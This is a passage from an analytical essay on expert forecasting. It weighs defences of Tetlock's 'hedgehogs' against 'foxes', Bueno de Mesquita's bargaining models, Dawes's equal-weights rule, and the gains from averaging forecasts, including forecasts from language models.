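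The address also contained predictions that turned out worse. Friedman expected people to take decades to adjust fully to inflation, but they adjusted much faster. He thought a central bank could not hold interest rates down for long without buying ever more securities and eventually causing inflation to rise. He wanted it to aim for steady growth in the money supply. According to Cochrane, later decades "have not been that kind" to these views. Between 2008 and 2018, the Federal Reserve held rates near zero for years and bank reserves grew from $10 billion to $3 trillion, yet inflation hardly moved.

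Cochrane's ideal hedgehog is also more modest than the ones in Tetlock's study. In Cato Unbound he praised Friedman for not producing a quarterly inflation forecast, and said that good hedgehogs keep to a few principles because they know that nobody has detailed answers. (Friedman did sometimes forecast inflation. Nelson (2024) cites a letter to the Wall Street Journal in which a friend pointed out that Friedman had correctly predicted it for 1978 and 1979.) A theory can also justify caution. If everyone knew a bank run was coming tomorrow, depositors would withdraw today, so an economist who accepts this reasoning should not claim to know the date of the next run. This defence of cautious theorists does not cover the overconfident hedgehogs in Tetlock's study.

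### Can conditional forecasts be scored?

Robin Hanson, an economist who advocates betting on forecasts, replied to Cochrane in Cato Unbound that researchers can score conditional forecasts by waiting to see which conditions come true and scoring the forecasts attached to those. The difficulty is that they would have to collect many more forecasts. Tetlock collected about 28,000. If one condition in five came true, a study would need 140,000 conditional forecasts to be able to score that many. Hanson asked whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a study, and found it "a bit suspicious" that the hedgehogs' defenders showed no interest in helping to design one.

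Hanson's method would still miss part of what Cochrane cares about. Suppose one economist expects 1% growth with a stimulus and a 1% contraction without it, while another expects 1% growth either way. Congress passes the stimulus, and the economy grows by 1%. Both economists get a perfect score even though they disagree about what the stimulus did, and nobody can observe how the economy would have done without it. A researcher could distinguish between the two by asking about policies that some places adopt and similar places do not, ideally with a lottery deciding which places adopt them, but few questions about war or recession take that form.

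In Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock raised the more practical objection that governments rarely enact the exact policy a forecaster had in mind. When a forecast fails, the forecaster can say that its condition was never met, as some of Tetlock's experts did.

A follower of Friedman could have excused his prediction in the same way if it had failed. The prediction applied only if the central bank held unemployment below the natural rate, and Cochrane quotes Friedman's warning that the bank "cannot know" what that rate is. If inflation had stayed steady with unemployment at 3%, the follower could have concluded that the natural rate was 3% or lower. The prediction is a fair test of Friedman's theory only if someone gives a figure for the natural rate beforehand.

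Gardner and Tetlock had two further reasons for doubting Cochrane. There was almost no evidence that experts predicted changes of policy or regime, the usual conditions in conditional forecasts, any better than they predicted wars or growth. Considerable evidence also showed that people become less accurate when they judge longer combinations of events, as happened to the foxes in the scenario exercises.

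These points are weaker than they look, because they mostly concern the probability that a policy will be adopted and will then have a certain effect. If x is the policy and y the effect, that probability is

P(x and y) = P(x) × P(y given x).

An economist might give a stimulus a 40% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 70% chance of lifting growth above 2%. The chance of both is 28%. Cochrane claims special skill only with the 70% estimate, and an economist can be bad at predicting Congress and still understand what a stimulus does. The objection is stronger when the effect depends on a long causal chain, with consumers spending the money, firms hiring and the central bank leaving rates alone, because each link adds a chance of error.

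Gardner and Tetlock agreed that Cochrane's hypothesis deserved a systematic test, though they doubted it would pass. His argument is therefore still a reason to be careful about applying Tetlock's result to policy advice. It isn't evidence that hedgehogs give better policy advice, because the few admired hedgehogs Cochrane names, such as Friedman and Ronald Reagan, could be matched by others whose policies failed.

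### Which experts took part

Bueno de Mesquita objects to Tetlock's decision to study experts. In his view, experts are people who have accumulated an unusual number of facts, and nobody should have expected this to make them good at prediction. He points out that during the Cold War, liberals and conservatives both knew that the two superpowers were building up enormous arsenals. Liberals feared an uncontrolled arms race and predicted that treaties would prevent one, while conservatives predicted that strong weapons and alliances would keep the peace. Both groups had the same facts but made different predictions because of their ideologies.

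Bueno de Mesquita would rather rely on theory that researchers have tested across many cases. Someone who wants to forecast human-rights policy in China could ask a specialist in Chinese history and culture, or someone who studies what leads governments anywhere to tighten or loosen their control. The second expert relies on a "covering law", a general rule meant to apply to every case of a certain kind, and Bueno de Mesquita identifies this approach with the hedgehog. He argues that the approach had barely had an equal opportunity to show its strengths and weaknesses because so few scholars of international politics used quantitative methods.

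Steve LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book for an investment research site reports an answer to such complaints. The hedgehogs in the study held very different ideologies, and the experts' other characteristics had no clear connection with accuracy, so a different mix of experts should not have changed the result. This is a good reply to anyone who suspects that Tetlock happened to recruit hedgehogs with the wrong politics, but it doesn't adequately answer Bueno de Mesquita, because studying hedgehogs with many different untested theories can't show whether tested theories forecast well.

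His complaint limits what the study can show about formal theory, but it matters less for readers deciding whether to believe a commentator. If few of Tetlock's experts used tested theories, the same is probably true of the commentators those readers come across. Hanson also wanted theorists to compete openly against a wide range of foxes. He did not think contests between quantitative methods were enough, since most of the entrants were probably hedgehogs.

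Bueno de Mesquita quotes and answers Tetlock's example of general theory leading people astray. The Financial Times once asked its readers to choose a number from 0 to 100 and offered a prize for coming closest to two-thirds of the average choice. If others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is about 22. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, repeating this reasoning leads to zero. The winning number was around 18, so readers who chose zero lost because others had not carried the reasoning that far.

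Bueno de Mesquita replies that the readers were playing a different game, because anyone who chose zero could expect to tie with many others and have only a small chance of the prize. A clever player therefore had reason to choose a higher number. He calculates that the result would be about 18.7 if players stop after four or five rounds of reasoning and spread their choices over the steps. This is impressively close to the actual result, but he calculated it after that result was known. A theory that can explain both 0 and 18 is useful to a forecaster only if the forecaster can tell beforehand which to expect.

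### Bold predictions and false alarms

Gardner and Tetlock found another defence of hedgehogs more plausible than Cochrane's. They wrote in Cato Unbound that hedgehogs make bold forecasts and account for a disproportionate share of the correct calls when something very surprising happens. The Long Now Foundation lists some of their successes, including civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. Hedgehogs also predicted a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a rise in the Dow Jones index to 36,000, none of which had happened by the time of Tetlock's 2007 talk.

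We can learn very little from the successes alone. In a passage that Bueno de Mesquita quotes, Tetlock observes that anyone can predict every future war by predicting war all the time. To judge bold forecasting, we also need to know how many false alarms come with each hit and how confident the forecaster was each time.

Suppose ruptures, such as coups or financial crashes, happen in 5% of cases. A forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 1.805 for each rupture and 0.005 for every other case, for an average of 0.05 × 1.805 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.095. This score is hard to beat, even though the forecaster knows nothing about any particular case.

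Now suppose a hedgehog uses a theory to give a 50% chance to every rupture that occurs, which would be a remarkable achievement. The ruptures would add only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the hedgehog's average score. To match the forecaster who always says 5%, the hedgehog could then add 0.07 from the remaining 95% of cases. If the hedgehog gives all of those the same probability p, they add 0.95 × 2p², which reaches 0.07 when p is about 19%. The hedgehog therefore beats the other forecaster only if p is below about 19%.

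Most hedgehogs would instead warn of trouble in some cases and not in others. The next table shows what happens when a forecaster usually says 5% but occasionally gives a higher figure.

| Probability given in an alarm | Improvement from a hit | Cost of a false alarm | False alarms that cancel out one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.525 | 0.075 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 1.305 | 0.495 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 1.785 | 1.615 | 1.1 |
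| 100% | 1.805 | 1.995 | 0.9 |

A forecaster who gives ruptures a 20% chance can raise seven false alarms for each hit without losing accuracy overall, whereas one who declares them certain has to be right more than half the time. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's hedgehogs tended to be wrong more often than right when they were boldest. A theory that picks out dangerous cases could still have helped them if they had given those cases a 20% or 30% chance of rupture.

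False alarms can spoil a statistical model too. Bueno de Mesquita describes an early attempt by Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie to predict changes of regime between 1950 and 1970. Of their 138 predictions, 50 were wrong, including 27 false alarms. They would have done at least as well by predicting no change every time.

Hedgehogs can argue that the hits are worth all the false alarms, which Gardner and Tetlock call a value judgement. Failing to predict a war may be far worse than preparing for one that never comes. That justifies taking precautions against unlikely events, but not exaggerating how likely they are. Suppose an unexpected crash would cost a company 100 units and preparation would prevent the whole loss. At a 5% chance of a crash, the company should pay up to 5 units to prepare. If a forecaster says 50% to get its attention, it may pay 20 units, 15 more than the protection is worth.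 Cochrane similarly recommended in Cato Unbound that people insure against events according to how painful they would be as well as how probable they are.

A reader who knows a hedgehog's record can also correct for the exaggeration. Imagine 100 cases with five ruptures. The hedgehog gives 50% to all five and to 13 cases where nothing happens, and 5% to the rest. The average score is about 0.094, almost the same as from always saying 5%. Five of the 18 warnings were right, so a reader could treat each warning as a 28% chance and give the other cases 0%. If the pattern continued, this use of the hedgehog's warnings would improve the score to about 0.072.

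People usually hear about a forecaster's correct bold prediction but not the rest of the record. Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose 20 reckless forecasters predict a crash half the time and 80 careful ones do so 5% of the time, all without any insight. In a year when a crash comes, about ten reckless forecasters and four careful ones will have predicted it, so someone who chooses one of those 14 to trust will probably choose a reckless one.

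The paper reports that two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts fit this result. Harvard Business Review's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020) says that in Denrell's study of interest-rate and inflation forecasts, the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events (six) had the worst overall accuracy, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* mentions a forecaster named Sohn, who ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before a notable success. None of this work, as these accounts describe it, sorted forecasters into hedgehogs and foxes, but it does explain how someone can earn a reputation for foresight with a method that usually fails.

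Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest that clients may know that hedgehogs are usually wrong. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for fund managers, who consulted several forecasters and wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He thinks a pessimistic and an optimistic hedgehog were useful for marking out that range, whereas a hedgehog who moved towards the consensus would have been just another fox.

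They also cite experiments in which group members thought harder about opposing arguments when someone sincerely disagreed with them than when someone was only playing devil's advocate. Hedgehogs may therefore be more useful to others if they really believe their theories. Their stated probabilities will still be too high. The fund managers' approach works only for people who also listen to someone else.

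### Adjusting the scores

Tetlock gave a chapter of his book to the hedgehogs' defence and changed the scoring in several ways to see whether they could catch up with the foxes. Experts who had predicted disasters that never came said they had made "the right mistake", since it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this value judgment, but Collins reports that the gap remained. Extra credit for bold forecasts that came true did not close it either. LeCompte says no reasonable amount of credit could make up for the hedgehogs' many misses.

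Hedgehogs might also have scored worse because their questions were harder, since an expert who makes forecasts about a volatile country will look worse than one who makes them about a stable country. Adjusting for difficulty improved both groups' scores, but the hedgehogs still did not catch up. Allowing for disputes about whether a forecast had failed did not help them either, because foxes and hedgehogs raised such disputes about equally often.

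Hedgehogs gained more from partial credit for near misses because they had more misses. But LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments eliminated the difference between them and foxes. In a hypothetical case, one forecaster gives a government a 90% chance of falling, another gives it 30%, and the government survives a confidence vote by a single vote. Normally the first forecaster scores 1.62 and the second 0.18, where lower is better. If the judges treat the result as half a fall, the scores move much closer, to 0.32 and 0.08. For the two to draw level, the judges would have to count the government as 60% fallen, although it is still in office.

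Allowances for near misses ought to apply to correct forecasts as well as wrong ones. If a government narrowly survives and the expert who predicted its fall was almost right, then the expert who predicted its survival was almost wrong. When a government falls by one vote, the expert who doubted it would fall deserves some credit too. Collins notes that experts often excused their own forecasts this way and almost never excused their rivals'. By the end of the study, some experts who had started out confident in their abilities sounded sceptical about forecasting in general.

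A few hedgehogs gave a different excuse, saying they made public predictions to influence people or attract reporters. This may be true, but LeCompte says this motive had no apparent connection with thinking style or accuracy, so it can't explain why hedgehogs scored worse. They also took part anonymously, so they had little to gain from showing off.

### Judging one theory rather than one person

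Tetlock's adjustments answer the claim that hedgehogs as a group were better forecasters than their scores suggested, but they do not show that every hedgehog's theory was bad. The hedgehogs' theories contradicted one another, so many of them had to be wrong whatever happened. Some hedgehogs said that long-term trends would eventually vindicate them, but Collins points out that only a few could be right. We would therefore expect a low average for the group even if it included an economist with an excellent theory of inflation.

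It is hard to recognise that economist in advance. If 20 people each make a bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, and the predictions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Whoever succeeds will look prophetic, even if all 20 were guessing. A single successful bold prediction is therefore weak evidence for a theory, although it is stronger if the theorist explained beforehand how the event would come about and the steps then happened in that order. Friedman's account, in which unemployment falls and then rises again as people come to expect inflation, has this advantage over a bare prediction that prices would rise.

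When people know only that a commentator is confident and explains everything by one idea, Tetlock's finding is a good reason to discount the forecast. If they can examine the theory, its record of tested predictions is a better guide, as long as that record includes false alarms. If the forecast is conditional, they can also ask for a figure that would show whether the condition has been met.

They should also judge each part of the theory separately. Friedman's argument about expectations did well in the 1970s, and his reputation grew. Someone who therefore also trusted his views on interest rates would have expected inflation after 2008 that had still not arrived by 2018.

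## The case for combining them: when many weak cues beat one strong argument

Bueno de Mesquita prefers theory to expert opinion, but he doesn't think forecasters have to choose between the fox's approach and the hedgehog's. In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, he describes using both. He acts "like a fox" by collecting facts from many experts, then "as a hedgehog" by putting all those facts into one game-theoretic model to produce the forecast.

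### Facts from experts, forecasts from a model

Bueno de Mesquita's method suits disputes whose possible outcomes lie along a line, such as how far a government will cut a subsidy. He asks experts which people or groups want to influence the decision, what outcome each currently advocates, how much clout each has, how much each cares about the issue and how flexible each is. A computer model, rather than the experts, then predicts the outcome by simulating rounds of bargaining, assuming that each side prefers outcomes closer to the one it wants.

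This means the experts don't have to do the task that Tetlock found they did badly. A Soviet specialist who always expects stability can still report accurately which ministers oppose a reform. The experts still have to use some judgement, though, because nobody can look up a minister's clout or flexibility.

Bueno de Mesquita writes that the CIA and academic specialists credit methods like his with being right about 90% of the time. Tetlock replied that a 90% hit rate is no achievement for someone forecasting dry weather in Phoenix. The questions were harder than that, and included who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. But the 90% does not show that the model added anything. According to Bueno de Mesquita, the former CIA analyst Stanley Feder found that the model and the experts who supplied its data both pointed in the right direction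 about 90% of the time. The model was exactly right in about 60% of cases, though, twice as often as the experts.

In Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock asked for a contest under a neutral arbiter who would fix the scoring rules in advance, and for a breakdown of the method to find out which part made it accurate. Above all, they wanted to know whether the model could beat the average forecast of the same experts. An average often beats 80% or more of the people whose forecasts it combines, so a model can outperform most experts individually and still be no more accurate than their average.

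Bueno de Mesquita accepted the challenge in Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), though he doubted that taking the model apart would reveal much, because its parts interact. In Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway*, he recounts having already won a 2003 contest in which a US defence agency tested about six quantitative methods on the same questions about al-Qaeda's tactics and targets. That contest compared only formal methods, so it could not show how his compares with averaged expert opinion.

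His tests on decisions of the European Union come closer. The political scientist Christopher Achen had found that a simple average of the governments' opening positions predicted these decisions about as well as elaborate bargaining models did, or better. The average gives more weight to governments that have more influence and care more about the issue:

predicted outcome = sum of (influence × salience × position) ÷ sum of (influence × salience),

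where salience means how much a government cares. Suppose three governments want outcomes of 20, 40 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The first has twice the influence of each of the others but cares half as much. All three then get equal weight, and the prediction is about 47.

Bueno de Mesquita compared his model with this average on three sets of issues. The errors are percentages of the scale.

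| EU issues | Model, mean error | Weighted average, mean error | Model, median error | Weighted average, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with complete data | 8.9 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 12.5 |
| 37 with no earlier agreed policy | 16.9 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 |

The model did clearly better on the nine issues with complete data, but that is a small sample. Across all 162 issues, the two methods performed almost equally well. Bueno de Mesquita explains that he had flexibility figures only for the first nine issues, so he had to give every government the same middling value on the rest. He also thinks many of the other issues involved more cooperation than his model allows for.

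Both explanations are reasonable, but they point to a weakness in the model. When he also replaced the flexibility figures for the nine issues with the middling value, the model's mean error rose from 8.9 to 21.9. The weighted average doesn't use those figures, so its error stayed at 11.8. A detailed theory can therefore beat a simple average when its inputs are good, but do much worse when one of them is missing.

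None of this quite answers Gardner and Tetlock's main question. They wanted to see the average of the experts' own forecasts, but the weighted average combines the positions of governments.

Bueno de Mesquita also fed his model data from 1980 and had it predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year until 2008. In the 1980s, a rule that assumed no change did better, with a mean error of 8 points out of 100 compared with the model's 16. From 2001 to 2008, the model did better, with an error of 19 points compared with the rule's 29. However, he ran this test when the outcomes were already known, so he knew that the Cold War had ended even though the model's inputs stopped in 1980.

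### Why averages work, and when they stop working

Averaging several estimates helps because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose a forecaster has n estimates of the same quantity. Each is right on average, but has random errors with variance s², meaning that the average squared error is s². If the errors of any two estimates have correlation r, the error variance of their average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

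The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n errors and dividing by n². The squared sum has n terms that multiply an error by itself, averaging s² each, and n(n − 1) terms that multiply two different errors, averaging rs² each. Adding more estimates shrinks the part of the formula that contains n, but the error variance can never fall below rs².

| Correlation between cues | Error variance, average of 10 | Error variance, average of 1,000 | Independent cues as good as the 10 |
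|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1s² | 0.001s² | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.28s² | 0.2008s² | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.55s² | 0.5005s² | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.82s² | 0.8002s² | 1.2 |

Suppose a deep model has an error variance of 0.5s², half that of any single cue. It loses to the average of ten independent cues, which has an error variance of 0.1s². But if the cues have a correlation of 0.5, the deep model beats the average of ten, and would still slightly beat the average of a thousand. With ten cues, the two approaches are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.44. Forecasters rarely have a figure for the correlation between their cues, so they often can't tell which approach would be more accurate.

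Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. If the deep model's errors are unrelated to those of the ten correlated cues, averaging the model's estimate with the cues' average gives an error variance of (0.5s² + 0.55s²) ÷ 4, or about 0.26s², roughly half that of either alone. Even if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is about 0.39s². A forecaster can therefore gain from a theory that is no more accurate than the cues, as long as it tends to be wrong on different occasions.

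The formula assumes that each estimate is right on average. Averaging does not remove a bias that they all share. If ten reports on a government's stability all come from ministers who exaggerate it, the average report will exaggerate it just as much.

Overlap matters just as much for a yes-or-no forecast. If a forecaster starts at even odds and each of ten independent cues multiplies the odds by 1.5, they rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the ten cues carry only as much information as two independent ones, the odds are 2.25 to 1 and the probability is 69%. Forecasting 98% when the true chance is 69% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.17. Overlooking contrary evidence can cause the same error, because ten independent cues in favour and eight equally strong ones against also give a probability of 69%.

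A strong argument can outweigh many weak ones. A single piece of evidence that multiplied the odds by 1,000 would count as much as about 17 independent cues of this kind. In politics, however, an argument that looks this strong may rest on a mistake. Suppose an argument implies a probability of 99.9% if it is sound, but has a 10% chance of being worthless, which would leave the forecaster at 50%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 95%. That is lower than the 98% from ten independent weak cues, but far higher than the 69% from ten that mostly repeat one another.

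### Sinick's many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, used to look for one strong argument on each important question. He recalls in *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* (2013) that his conclusions kept changing as new evidence came in. Some people he knew had steadier views, which later evidence tended to support, even though many of their individual arguments seemed too weak to mention. He concluded that they were relying on many weak arguments that pointed the same way.

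His example is the claim that taking a quantitative degree, such as engineering or economics, raises expected earnings. He gives six arguments. Graduates in these subjects earn more, and many well-paid jobs require quantitative skills. The degrees signal intelligence to employers, and they also teach students to test their beliefs. Conventional wisdom supports the claim, and his contrarian friends have never disputed it. Each argument has an obvious weakness; for example, graduates might earn more because they were already more capable before they started the degree.

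Sinick supposes that each argument has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.5%. He settles on about 90% confidence in the claim, rather than 98.5%, because the arguments overlap. Three independent arguments would give about the same figure, 87.5%.

Even three may be too many. Sinick notes that the conventional wisdom probably arose because people noticed that quantitative graduates earn more, which was his first argument. His friends' silence is also weak evidence if they shared the conventional view. The calculation also treats one sound argument as enough to establish the claim, but the claim could be false even if one of the arguments holds, so the 1.5% chance that every argument fails isn't the chance that the claim is false. Employers might really take a quantitative degree as a sign of intelligence, for example, while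 lower grades in quantitative courses keep some students out of law or medical school and cost them more than they gain.

A more worrying example from the discussion below the essay is an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the project looks good and impressive people are joining the field. A bubble could produce all four signs, so one mistake is enough to defeat all four arguments. Other readers pointed out that weak arguments are easy to find for almost any position. Someone who already wants to believe a claim can quickly collect ten without looking for any on the other side.

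Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, objected to another of Sinick's examples. Sinick had given some credence to Roger Penrose's unorthodox views on consciousness because Penrose was a great physicist and great physicists are often right. Yudkowsky replied that someone could produce many weak arguments against Penrose, and that Sinick hadn't looked for them. Sinick agreed that the weak arguments taken together counted against Penrose. He had meant only that an argument with a small chance of being right deserves a little weight. That rule is sensible, but it applies equally to every weak argument on the other side.

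### Karnofsky's sequences and clusters

A year later, Holden Karnofsky defended a similar approach to decisions in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. Sequence thinking means building one model of a problem, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means working out what to do from each of several perspectives, then weighing those answers against one another. Karnofsky acknowledged that this distinction has much in common with Tetlock's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes.

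Sequence and cluster thinking differ mainly in how they treat an uncertain argument for a dramatic conclusion. One huge number can decide the result of a sequence, while an uncertain perspective has limited influence in a cluster, however high the stakes it implies. In a cluster, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

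Karnofsky worries that one bad step can ruin a sequence. He cites Hanson's case for cryonics, which means preserving people's bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten conditions that would all have to hold and gave each a probability of between 50% and 80%. Together these imply an overall chance of between 0.1% and 11%. But if nine of the conditions have an 80% chance and the tenth really has one chance in 100,000, the overall chance is only about one in 750,000. The overall chance would also be much lower if Hanson had forgotten a condition that is very unlikely to hold.

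Karnofsky still thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. Sequence thinking makes assumptions explicit so that other people can criticise them, and it can lead to ideas that conventional wisdom would have ruled out. He also thinks it leads to deeper understanding, including better predictions in unfamiliar situations, where past patterns are little help. He recommends using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final decision.

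Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that limiting the influence of an argument makes people insensitive to scale. Suppose a charity promotes space colonisation, and astronomers discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. If "space is big" already had the maximum score, the discovery would not change the charity's rating. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but that it fails when the most is at stake. Nick Beckstead gave a more everyday example, in which several confident arguments, such as that an action would be rude or break company policy, should not outweigh an uncertain argument about a nuclear meltdown.

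These objections are stronger against using cluster thinking to make decisions than against using it to forecast. A forecaster can weigh many cues and put the chance of a meltdown at 1%, and someone else can then decide that 1% is far too high a risk to accept. The forecaster goes wrong by treating an uncertain argument as irrelevant to the decision.

Helen Toner raised a problem that applies to forecasts. A person with many reasons for a belief can switch to another when one fails, and this looks very much like rationalisation. Karnofsky admitted that he often confused the two. Beckstead advised re-examining the remaining arguments whenever one is badly weakened, which makes sense because an error in one may well affect the rest.

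Models that contradict each other pose another difficulty. Karnofsky had published a formal version of his approach, and Beckstead tried it on two models. One gives a value of 1,000 with a typical error of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with a typical error of 100. The formula weights each estimate by its precision and arrives at about 1,089. That is almost nine typical errors from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so both models rule it out. Owen Cotton-Barratt rightly concluded that at least one of the models must be badly wrong. The forecaster should check them and meanwhile treat 1,000 and 10,000 as separate possibilities. Averaging works when estimates differ because of random error, but random error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

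Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that adding a slightly altered copy of one model can change the answer even though it provides almost no new information. Karnofsky agreed and wrote that his formula assumed the models were independent, which "isn't right" and exaggerates how much each extra model adds.

### Dawes and the equal-weights rule

Cluster thinkers have to decide how much weight to give each perspective, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that getting the weights right can matter surprisingly little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares human judges with formulas that add up a few scores. Dawes first put the scores on a common scale so that test results in the hundreds would not swamp grades between 0 and 4. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

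| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat weights that statisticians had fitted to past cases, except in the psychiatric study. Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable without at least 15 or 20 cases per variable. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 variables, or about 78 patients per variable. The study of grades had only 90 students and ten variables, or nine students per variable.

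The judges did badly because people are much better at choosing and recording relevant information than at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and then rated each case's overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. This supports the division of labour in Bueno de Mesquita's method, in which experts provide the facts and a formula combines them, but it doesn't show that the formula has to be elaborate.

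Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, relays a warning that researchers should ask couples how happy they are before the counting starts, since the total may affect the answer.

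A forecaster who weights cues equally still has to choose the right variables and know whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. A larger army may protect a government if its generals are loyal but threaten it if they are not, so no single weight for the army's size will work in both cases. The forecaster could use a theory of how governments fall to judge which effect to expect.

Overlap between the cues is a problem here too. If ten cues each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and are uncorrelated with one another, Dawes's formula for equal weights gives their total a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome. If the cues correlate at 0.5 with one another, the total's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.40, not much better than a single cue's.

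In one study Dawes discusses, a single cue did slightly better than models that combined several. Loan officers used five financial ratios for each of 60 firms to predict which would go bankrupt, and on average they were right about 74% of the time. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave 80% accuracy, compared with about 78% for linear models with fitted weights. His results therefore support using a simple, consistent rule, but adding more variables does not always improve it.

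### One fox or a crowd of hedgehogs

A person can combine many ideas, and so can a group whose members each have only one. Tetlock told the statistician Nate Silver that foxes often do in their heads what would otherwise take a group of hedgehogs. Similarly, in his own data, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'.

Algebra explains how poor forecasters can make a good crowd. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, on any question, the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose an event happens after two hedgehogs gave it 90% and 30%, while two foxes gave it 65% and 55%. Both pairs average 60%, so the two averages are equally accurate, even though the hedgehogs' individual forecasts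 have a higher average squared error.

| Pair | Brier scores of the two members | Their mean score | Score of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Foxes | 0.245 and 0.405 | 0.325 | 0.32 |

The foxes are much better forecasters individually, but the two pairs are equally good. Someone who can consult only one person should prefer a fox, but an organisation that can consult twenty has less reason to exclude hedgehogs, provided they have different big ideas. Twenty Marxists or twenty libertarians would tend to make the same mistakes, so their average would be wrong in the same way. Twenty foxes who read the same newspapers could also have this problem.

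The comparison also suggests a limit to what foxes can do alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people. Averaging one person's estimates helps more if the person reconsiders the question from a different premise. A fox who tries several theories is doing something like this, but the same memory and prejudices affect every attempt.

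### Averaging forecasts from AI systems

Researchers can now run these experiments on language models, which often give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, found that averaging several independent runs was critical to accuracy and that minor variations on the plain average made no meaningful difference.

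Later studies also mostly found gains, though often small ones. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 lowered the Brier score by 6.6%. Taking the median of five runs lowered it by 2.7% for one of the models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). Averaging cannot reduce the part of the score that comes from the unpredictability of events, so the forecasts improved by more than these percentages suggest.

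Combining different models does not guarantee a larger gain. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models on 104 football matches and found that averaging their forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, or less than 1%, because the forecasts were so similar.

How impressive such results are depends on what the average is compared with. By the algebra above, an average always scores at least as well as its members do on average, so beating a typical member is unremarkable. The average may still score worse than the best member, although nobody may know in advance which member that will be.

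A model adds more to a combination when its mistakes differ from those of the other models. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but losing it mattered most because its forecasts were less like the others'. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since other models could take their place. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

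Disagreement among forecasters is only useful if it reflects different errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions, distinguishes weakly correlated errors from spread among the estimates. Adding a model that outputs random probabilities would increase the spread but lower the group's average accuracy. The recent work on small models cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, so averaging may help better models less.

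Giving the models different information may help more than adding another model. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) stored results from four search services for each question and let the models read one service's results at a time. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 2, more than the difference between the best and worst models. All the models forecast less accurately than prediction-market prices did. Where the gap was large, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of it to public information the models had not seen as to mistakes in reading the information they had. If a search misses an important news report, all four models that rely on that search will lack the information, and averaging their forecasts will not supply it.

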